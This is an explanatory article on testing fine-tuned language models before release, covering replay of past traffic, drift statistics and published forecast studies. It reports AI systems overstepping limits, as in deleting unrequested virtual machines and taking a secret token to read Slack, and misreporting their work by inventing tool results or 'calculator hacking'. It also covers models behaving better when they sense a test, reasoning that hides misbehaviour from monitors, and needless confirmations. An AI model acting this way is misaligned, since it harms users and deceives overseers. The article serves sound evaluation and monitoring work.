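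Researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change, but the free-form replies often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Albania's capital. Another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, showed no confirmed differences on 135 groups of personality prompts. On 50 groups of prompts about people and other named subjects, it showed about ten, including blank or incorrect answers. Because the differences found depend on the prompts, the support company's own traffic is a better source of prompts than any public collection.

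Each description cost about nine cents to produce and check, so cost is not a major obstacle. But a confirmed description shows only that the versions differ, and parts of it may be wrong. Someone has to decide whether the difference is a fault. If it is, the company can write a frozen grader for it and count how often the fault occurs across the whole sample.

Williams and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1 and found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Although they ran the audit after the release, it would have found the fault beforehand. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one fairly common fault, and Pope and colleagues warn that their own method may miss rare ones.

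### What distribution tests measure

Distribution tests compare a feature across all the replies instead of reading them one by one. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the customers on whom they built a credit model. To compare two model versions, the company sorts replies into categories and calculates:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

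Here q is a category's share of the incumbent's replies, and p is its share of the candidate's. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

Suppose the incumbent refuses 4% of requests and the candidate refuses 6%. With two categories, refusals and everything else, the index is:

PSI = 0.02 × ln(0.06 / 0.04) − 0.02 × ln(0.94 / 0.96) ≈ 0.009

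The index is far below the usual alarm level of 0.1, although refusals have risen by half, from about 4% to 6% of replies. At 200,000 replies a day, customers would get 4,000 more refusals daily. Refusals would have to triple, to about 12%, before the index reached 0.1. Comparing the two refusal rates directly works much better. In 10,000 replies from each version, the company would count about 400 and 600 refusals, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

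du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, discuss other problems with the index. The rule of thumb ignores sample size, and the index becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the two sets. That would happen if the candidate started doing something the incumbent never did. They also describe a measure of the largest relative change in any category, |p − q| / q, which would be 0.5 for the refusals. It catches changes in small categories but raises more false alarms there.

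The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits features with a natural order, such as reply length. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of the incumbent's replies with at most x words, and G(x) is the same share for the candidate. D is the widest gap between F(x) and G(x). If that gap is at 50 words, where F is 30% and G is 55%, D is 0.25. With a large sample, the test can detect differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, but few people would call the population unstable.

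Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts. It needs a function k that scores how similar two replies are, and asks whether replies from the same version resemble each other more than replies from different versions do:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

a and a′ are two of the incumbent's replies to a request, and b and b′ are two of the candidate's. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the incumbent's replies, 0.58 within the candidate's and 0.50 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. A permutation test, which shuffles the version labels, shows whether chance could explain the difference.

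In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies that host open models serve the original versions. Their similarity score counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77% of the time across the changes tested. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. A live request normally gets only one reply, so the support company would need to replay requests to generate the extra replies.

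Other versions of the method use different features. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choice of tool, where MMD² is the sum of squared differences between the choice rates. Suppose that, for questions about late parcels, the incumbent looks up the order 70% of the time, searches the help pages 20% of the time and uses no tool 10% of the time. If the candidate's rates are 50%, 20% and 30%, MMD² is 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08. *ASK-NN* (2026) compares texts that a language model has converted into lists of numbers. Its standard formula could give the wrong rate of false alarms on real text, but shuffling the labels brought the rate close to the intended level.

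### Detecting change without detecting harm

The support company trained its candidate, so it already knows the model has changed, and testing a newly fine-tuned model for any change at all is nearly pointless. Such tests can also detect very slight fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code at a very low learning rate, and after a single epoch their test could often detect the change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities a model gives to tokens, at up to a thousand times lower cost than earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to make such checks cheap enough to run regularly.

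The size of a change is also a poor guide to harm. Across pairs of model services, the distance Gao and colleagues measured explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap on programming problems. Two models can give equally wrong answers in very different words, and a candidate can make a reply wrong by changing only "30 days" to "14 days".

A test on scores for one behaviour is more useful than a test on text. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares toxicity scores from two versions of a model. The team can set a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the difference is within that tolerance. The bettor starts with one unit and wins when a program that has learned from earlier replies predicts how the next scores will differ. If the claim is true,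 the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the team can check the result after every batch without creating extra false alarms. Using hundreds of prompts, the test detected nearly 80% of even the mildest cases in which the researchers had deliberately removed a Llama model's safety training. But it reacts to a change in either direction, so someone still has to check whether toxicity rose or fell.

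Distribution tests are more useful where the company expects no change. For example, it can run them on customers' messages to check whether last month's replay set still resembles this week's traffic. It can also compare the incumbent's live replies with the same model's replies in the shadow pipeline. A difference between them would point to a fault in the shadow test.

### Separating the model from the traffic and the pipeline

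When both versions receive the same requests, a shift in traffic can't explain differences between their outputs. Running the current model through the shadow pipeline as a control shows how much difference the pipeline itself adds.

Twitter's (now X's) *Diffy* (2015) applied this idea to ordinary software. It sends each request to the new code and to two copies of the old code. The two old copies sometimes disagree, for instance because a response contains a time or a random value. Diffy measures how often they do and reports a problem only if the old and new code disagree clearly more often than that. It compares totals because single requests are misleading. If a response contains a random true-or-false value, then in a quarter of requests the two old copies will match while the new code differs, even though nothing is wrong.

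A language model needs a looser comparison, because two replies can mean the same thing in different words. Suppose a grader finds that two runs of the incumbent differ in meaning on 12% of requests, and that the incumbent and the candidate differ on 20%. Only the extra eight points are evidence that the candidate behaves differently.

The table applies the same reasoning to failure rates. Chance can affect every row. In every row except the first, both sides of the comparison answer the same requests.

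| Comparison | What can cause a difference | Bad replies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent live last month and this month | Traffic shift | 1.6% and 2.0% |
| Incumbent live and incumbent in the shadow pipeline | Pipeline | 2.0% and 3.0% |
| Incumbent twice in the shadow pipeline | Chance alone | 3.0% and 3.1% |
| Incumbent live and candidate in the shadow pipeline | Pipeline and model | 2.0% and 4.5% |
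| Incumbent and candidate, both in the shadow pipeline | Model | 3.0% and 4.5% |

A team without a control run would see only the fourth comparison and conclude that the candidate raises the rate of bad replies by 2.5 points. The estimate in the last row, 1.5 points, is fairer.

Comparing both versions inside the pipeline cancels only the error they share. If the pipeline adds one percentage point to any model's failure rate, the candidate's rate in service would be about 3.5%. If it multiplies the rate by 1.5, the candidate's rate in service would be about 3.0%. The candidate looks worse than the incumbent either way, but the company can't tell how much worse. The pipeline may also affect the two versions differently, since recorded tool responses will match the incumbent's calls more often than the candidate's. Counting unmatched calls separately for each version would show whether this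 is happening.

None of the comparisons in the table tests the effect of letting the candidate write the earlier replies in a conversation. Williams and colleagues measured this effect after release. They used the same pipeline to run the new model on conversations from its own deployment and on conversations from its predecessor's. Their results also show how large pipeline errors can be.

### Failures too rare to count easily

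Finding no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a failure occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

If the company checks 10,000 of the candidate's replies and finds none that reveals another customer's details, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 60 such replies a day. If the grader catches only 80% of these failures, the upper bound rises to 3.75 in 10,000.

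Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and independent samples, the number of replies needed from each version is:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Incumbent's failure rate | Candidate's failure rate | Replies needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 100 per 100,000 | 200 per 100,000 | 23,500 |
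| 10 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 15 per 100,000 | 785,000 |

Rates this low occur in practice. In Williams and colleagues' data, the deployed GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in about 14 replies per 100,000 and disallowed self-harm content in about 4. The support company could collect 235,000 pairs in a little over a day if it copied all its traffic, but would need more than three weeks if it copied only 5%. Sending both versions the same requests reduces the number of pairs needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. If the candidate in the third row failed on half of the requests that the incumbent failed on, about 157,000 pairs would be enough.

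A ratio of small counts can be large by chance. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to each failure count and 1 to each number of replies. If the incumbent has no failures in 100,000 replies and the candidate has four in the same number, the adjusted rates differ by a factor of nine. But if the two versions were equally likely to fail, all four failures would come from the candidate one time in 16. The company should read the four replies before it relies on the ratio.

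An open-ended audit needs an even larger sample because it may miss a pattern that appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 replies, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those that occur in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. If a perfect grader had found no failures, the bound would have been 0.4 per 100,000.

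Oversampling risky requests can greatly reduce the number of replies needed. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of messages as risky, for instance because they mention someone else's account, and most failures occur in those messages. The company samples 10,000 risky messages and 40,000 others, then weights the results by each group's share of traffic. Each failure on a risky message then adds 0.1 per 100,000 to the estimated failure rate, while each failure on another message adds about 2.5 per 100,000.

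| | Expected failures in 10,000 risky messages | Expected failures in 40,000 others | Weighted rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Candidate | 180 | 0.8 | 20 |

By the same approximation, these 50,000 replies from each version are at least as likely to reveal the doubling as 235,000 drawn uniformly. Collecting the risky messages would take five days of full traffic, because only 2,000 arrive each day.

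The saving depends on the classifier, which detects only the kinds of danger that somebody anticipated. If the candidate has a new fault that appears in ordinary messages, only the 40,000 ordinary messages in the sample can reveal it. Even if none of them shows a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for such messages is 7.5 per 100,000, nearly as high as the incumbent's whole failure rate. The company should keep a large ordinary sample even if it rarely contains a failure.

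A team can also make failures more common by changing the model instead of the requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. It then weights each reply y by:

weight = probability of y from the real model / probability of y from the unsafe version

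If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. This weighting estimates the risk for a given request, so the team still has to choose the requests well. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the support company has.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad reply to each test request, then extrapolates from the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict how high they will go when many more people use the model. The forecast assumes that future requests will resemble past ones and that the test set already includes some of the dangerous kind. A price rise or a new product could make both assumptions false.

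## How well shadow results have predicted behaviour after release

The only direct way to check a forecast from a shadow run is to release the candidate and measure the same failures in service. Williams and colleagues did this for successive versions of ChatGPT's reasoning models. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. This let them test replay on three model changes. In replay, the new model writes one reply to a conversation from when its predecessor was in service.

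The study covered 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies with the same prompts before and after each release, so the study tests the replay but not the grader's accuracy. If the grader missed half of all hateful replies both times, the forecast could look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates were both too low.

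### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues could compare replay with OpenAI's hard prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. They checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or a fall in each category for three changes of model, making 27 comparisons.

| Actual change in the failure rate | Comparisons | Replay correct | Hard prompts correct |
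|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Replay predicted large changes much better than the hard prompts did, but small changes no better. Its lead on large changes depends heavily on one category, extremism, which accounted for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model had passed every hard prompt in that category, so the scores were tied and couldn't predict a change in either direction. In the ten cases outside extremism, replay was right in nine and the hard prompts in seven.

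Replay was right and hard prompts were wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the extremism cases are excluded, the split is two to none, which would occur by chance a quarter of the time. The 3% figure probably overstates the evidence for replay, because one change in training can affect several categories at once, so the cases are not independent.

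The figure of 12 out of 13 is also hard to use when deciding on a release, because it covers only the categories that turned out to change a lot. Before release, a team knows only what replay predicts. In the published rates, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in ten of them. It also got the direction right in ten of the 15 comparisons where it predicted a smaller change. A large predicted change is therefore worth taking seriously, although its size may be badly wrong. For example, replay predicted that GPT-5.2 would give unsafe replies about self-harm less than a fifth as often as GPT-5.1, but the rate in service hardly changed.

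### Predicting how common it will be

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were around ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of these failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knew which were common and which were rare could achieve a high correlation.

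A better test is whether replay beats the lazy forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replay forecasts with the rates they had already measured for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real outcome would be if the forecast were correct:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures in N real replies. Lower scores are better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66), so the study found no overall gain from using it. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as failures per 100,000 replies.

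| Failure | GPT-5.2 in service | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
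| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of invented tool results almost exactly. It also suggested that calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, would nearly disappear, but calculator hacking tripled. Both behaviours involve tools, so a team could not have guessed in advance which forecast to trust. Calculator hacking alone accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap between the average scores of replay and the lazy forecast.

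Replay did better than a forecast of no change from the previous version in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the nine that changed less. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, and where behaviour doesn't change, the previous version's rate is a very hard forecast to beat. But a forecast of no change can't identify a regression, so a method that catches most of the large changes is more useful for a release decision, even if it is somewhat worse on average.

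### Forecasts revised after release

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI would not have had them when it decided to release the model.

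The team then found two mistakes in the comparison figures for replay. Somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and the calculation for the hard prompts was wrong. Both mistakes had made replay look better. The table gives the p-value for replay's advantage at each stage.

| Forecasts | Against last version's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
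| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after changes to the replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| With the two mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three rows. But with only nine or 20 categories, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so the first row is only weak evidence for or against replay.

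### Pipeline error and traffic error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service or because the new model's conversations differ from the old one's. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the replay again after its release, this time on conversations from its own deployment. That control gives:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / control) × (control / actual rate)

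The first factor is the traffic error, because the model and the pipeline are the same on both sides and only the conversations differ. The second is the pipeline error. Suppose the support company's replay forecasts that 3.6% of replies will be bad, and the true rate is 2.0%. If the control gives 3.0%, the traffic error is 1.2-fold and the pipeline error is 1.5-fold, which multiply to 1.8. The two errors can also offset each other. If the forecast were 2.1% and the control still gave 3.0%, the forecast would be close to the true rate even though the pipeline overstated that rate by half.

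For GPT-5.4, the pipeline caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect pipeline, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, instead of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. This is fairly encouraging because engineers can fix a pipeline, and Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the software mismatch that they blame for most of the pipeline error. They report less about traffic error in harder conditions. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in the same product, with much the same users. A release with a new tool or a new kind of customer could change the conversations far more, and they warn against assuming that the method would still work.

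A pipeline error can distort a measured rate but have much less effect on the comparison between models, as it did for harassment. After release, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56 replies per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 in 63. In replay, the rates were 37.6 and 36.5, which are undercounts of about 33% and 42%. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would therefore have suggested a large improvement. Comparing the two replay rates suggests almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise from 56 to 63.

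### Finding failures that nobody was tracking

There is little evidence on how well shadow results predict new kinds of failure. The audit of replayed GPT-5.1 conversations found calculator hacking, but only in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of 700,000 real conversations found none.

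That is the lowest rate that an audit needing ten examples can rule out with a sample of this size. An audit of 10,000 of the support company's replies could rule out rates only down to 0.2%, so a model could pass it and still send almost 400 bad replies a day.

The prediction came true, but GPT-5.4 apparently introduced no new failure, so we can infer little about whether replay would have caught one.

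### Coding agents and public conversations

Williams and colleagues tested their simulated tools by showing GPT-5.4 a real continuation of an OpenAI employee's coding session and a simulated one, and asking it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a bare simulator, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had the restored code and the other aids described earlier.

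That result shows only that this judge could no longer tell the difference after the researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's instructions and the judge's. Forecasting depends more on whether the failure rates match. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This tests only for pipeline error, since the model and the sessions were the same.

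The researchers also replayed WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to see what an outsider could learn without OpenAI's private data. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are better than one might expect from such old conversations, but they still suggest that a company with a few weeks of its own traffic should use that first. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

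### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, it will pass and then misbehave after release. One argument for replay is that real conversations contain few signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using three measures.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Standard evaluations |
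|---|---|---|---|
| A detector calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole conversation and classified it as real use or a test. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or doing homework.

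These differences are large and not due to chance. But the experiment was an easy case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had written itself. A candidate has to continue a conversation written in another model's style, and a model that can recognize its own style might detect the mismatch.

GPT-5.2 is also a year old, and some newer models seem to notice tests more often. When Anthropic audits a model, it looks for signs in the model's internal activity that the model believed it was being tested and that this belief influenced a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the audit transcripts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

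A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that they could cheat on, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an offline test could make a newer model look several times safer than it is and bias the comparison with an older incumbent in its favour.

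These newer results make realistic inputs more valuable, but none of them comes from replayed chats, so they don't show that a 2026 model would mistake a replayed chat for a real one.

### GPT-5.6: a regression that monitoring confirmed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes how the company replayed ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment with both GPT-5.5 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two replays with each other removes much of the pipeline error. Two changes in disallowed content stood out. Sexual content rose by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of categories. At that level, ten categories with no real change would produce up to one false alarm on average, so either change could be noise.

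The hard prompts in the same document gave a different result. The share of safe replies to prompts about sexual content was almost the same for the two models, at 94.4% and 94.8%, but on gore it fell from 80.0% to 70.8%. A team with only the hard prompts would have investigated gore and ignored sexual content. Finding out which method was right would require rates from live use.

OpenAI also measured the pipeline error by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be sampling noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were not. OpenAI had also hoped to check the ChatGPT forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, but it had since changed the pipeline too much for a fair test.

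The most useful result comes from OpenAI, which replayed its employees' coding-agent sessions and counted actions at severity level 3, meaning those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In the replays, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, the company's monitoring found increases "of similar magnitude". In one real case, a user asked the model to delete three particular virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking.

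Here a replay showed a serious regression and real use confirmed it, evidence of a kind the ChatGPT study mostly lacks. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI describes the agreement in words without listing the rates side by side. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the replayed traffic was closer to the new model's than it would otherwise have been. The people in those sessions also went on to use the new model, which makes prediction easier. A company testing on its customers' conversations can often meet that condition.

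### GPT-6 Astra: fewer flags, more awareness

By contrast, OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a large improvement. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and an automatic monitor graded the final turn of each.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
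| Tasks in which the reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The difference between 34 flags and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. Despite the overall improvement, Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. In one example, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

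The last row of the table is the main reason for doubt. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test more than three times as often as Sol's, which may partly explain why Astra behaved better. In the original sessions, which several models had produced, the rate was only 0.76%. Either the replayed coding work contains clues that real work doesn't, or Astra's reasoning shows this awareness more often even in real work. These figures aren't enough to tell which.

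To check whether Astra's improvement came from recognising tests, OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, so those tasks don't explain the whole improvement. Astra may still have recognised some tests without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI's other results make this harder to dismiss, because they show that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and that its reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often.

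The same finding raises a second problem. The monitor reads the reasoning to decide what to flag, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor will miss more of its bad actions. The monitor would have to catch Astra's severity 3 actions less than half as often as Sol's for the two models to be equally bad at that level. That would be a very large drop, especially as many severity 3 actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning. A smaller drop could still account for part of the improvement. Astra may also be part of a wider trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

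The change was larger in the card's special-purpose tests than in the replay. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. A sceptic could conclude that training had fixed the behaviour only in the situations OpenAI was worried about and left the underlying tendency in place. OpenAI replies that it built no training tasks to target this test, although it did penalise cheating in general. On September 9 it added to the card that seeing no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, which is fair but doesn't settle the disagreement. The halving in the replay is probably the better estimate of the change OpenAI's engineers would notice, because the replay used their own tasks.

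### Evidence from robots and hospitals

*Governed Capability Evolution*, in which shadow deployment accounted for 40% of the detected regressions, is easy to overrate. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, with a robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each of these three skills, the researchers prepared six harmless updates and eight deliberately broken ones. They ran the comparison five times with different random seeds.

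The 40% is a share of detections, and one faulty update could set off several. Isolated tests produced 48 detections per run from 24 faulty updates. *Governed Capability Evolution* estimates that removing the shadow stage would reduce the number of faulty updates stopped from 18 of 24 (75%) to 16 (about 67%), and raise the share of activated updates that lead to unsafe behaviour from zero to 6.2%. The researchers calculated these estimates from recordings of the full process, and a partial rerun agreed with them to within two percentage points. Stopping two more faulty updates in 24 is worthwhile, but it is a smaller benefit than "40% of regressions" suggests. The researchers also chose the faults, so even this result depends on their choices as much as on the method.

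Hospitals test medical prediction models in a similar way, called a silent trial. The model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see the predictions, which researchers later compare with what happened. In one respect this is a stronger test than a shadow run of a chat assistant, because researchers can eventually check every prediction against whether the patient had the disease, which the hidden prediction couldn't affect. The support company could likewise check some claims in the candidate's replies against later events. If a shadow reply gives Thursday as a parcel's arrival date, the company can check on Friday whether it came. A silent trial shares the main weakness of a shadow run, since it can't show how doctors would have acted on the predictions.

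### What carries over to a company's own fine-tune

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI comparing its own successive releases, and none comes from a customer's fine-tuned model. OpenAI mostly counted rare safety failures among hundreds of thousands of conversations. The support company mainly wants to know about wrong refund rules and unanswered questions, which are far more common, so its forecasts should be less noisy. But its assistant uses a tool to look up an order before many of its replies, and some of OpenAI's worst forecasts involved tools.

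A fine-tuned candidate is usually built from the same original model as the incumbent, so the two may write more alike than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do. If so, the old conversation histories would be less unusual for the candidate, and the traffic error would be smaller. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

The practice of comparing replay with replay carries over better than any of the numbers. In the previous section's example, 2.0% of the incumbent's live replies were bad, and the candidate's forecast rate in service was about 3.0%, assuming the pipeline inflated both versions' rates by the same ratio. If the company's forecasts were about as accurate as OpenAI's, the true rate would lie between 2.0%, the incumbent's own rate, and 4.5% only about half the time. That is too rough to plan staffing or refunds around. The comparison inside the pipeline, 3.0% for the incumbent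 against 4.5% for the candidate on the same requests, is much better evidence that the candidate is worse.

The company can measure how accurate its forecasts are by recording them before each release and running the same graders on real traffic two weeks later. It should keep the old version of the pipeline until then, or it will be unable to check them, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-5.5. It also has to record the forecasts for candidates it rejects, even though it will never learn whether those were right. If it releases only candidates with good forecasts, some of them will have looked good by luck, so failure rates after release will tend to be higher than predicted even if the pipeline is unbiased.

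## Deciding on release and widening it in stages

By the end of the shadow run, the support company has found that its fine-tuned model replies better on one subject, replies slightly worse on others, and refuses more often. The company can use statistics to estimate how certain each difference is, but not to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. As with the margin, it has to decide what it will accept before it sees any scores.

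### Limits that block release

In its work on scanning code for leaked passwords and keys, GitHub ranked its criteria in advance, with the goal of reducing false alarms. A change could advance only if any fall in recall, the share of real secrets that the scanner catches, stayed within a preset range. Without this limit, a scanner that never raised an alarm would have scored best. Speed, cost and reliability had their own limits. The version that went on to live testing removed 95% of false alarms on the offline test set and kept recall within its range.

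For the support company, a few named failures should block release however much the candidate improves elsewhere, such as revealing another customer's details, issuing a refund above the authorised amount or helping someone take over an account. Breaches of legal requirements should block it too. For example, the EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, and a candidate trained on human agents' chats could easily learn to introduce itself as "Anna from the billing team". The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Act's transparency duties took effect.

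No test can show that a failure never happens, so each limit needs a number, such as no confirmed case in 10,000 shadow replies. Even then, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. For the worst failures, the company also needs a safeguard outside the model, such as an order system that rejects large refunds.

Losses in tone, speed, cost or average accuracy can be traded against gains, within a margin. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* is stricter and requires a new version to be significantly better than the incumbent in offline tests before any user sees it. That makes sense for a repair, whose only purpose is to improve on the incumbent. It would be too strict for a routine update that teaches the assistant about new products, which only has to be no worse on everything else.

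### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is that the candidate must pass every test. This makes it hard to dismiss a failure, but each added test makes a harmless candidate more likely to fail, and a team that keeps rejecting good models will start loosening its limits. A fixed target can also keep the worse model in service. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* gives an invented example of an insurer that wants 90% of the details its model extracts from claims to be correct. The incumbent gets 72% right and the repaired version 88%. The insurer sensibly moves the repaired version to a canary, but a strict rule would have left the incumbent in place.

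Model quality can decline slowly even if every release passes its tests. If the tests allow a loss of up to 2 points, four successive releases could each lose one point and pass, leaving customers with a model four points worse than the original. Statisticians call this problem biocreep in drug trials. The company can guard against it by also comparing every candidate with one fixed older version.

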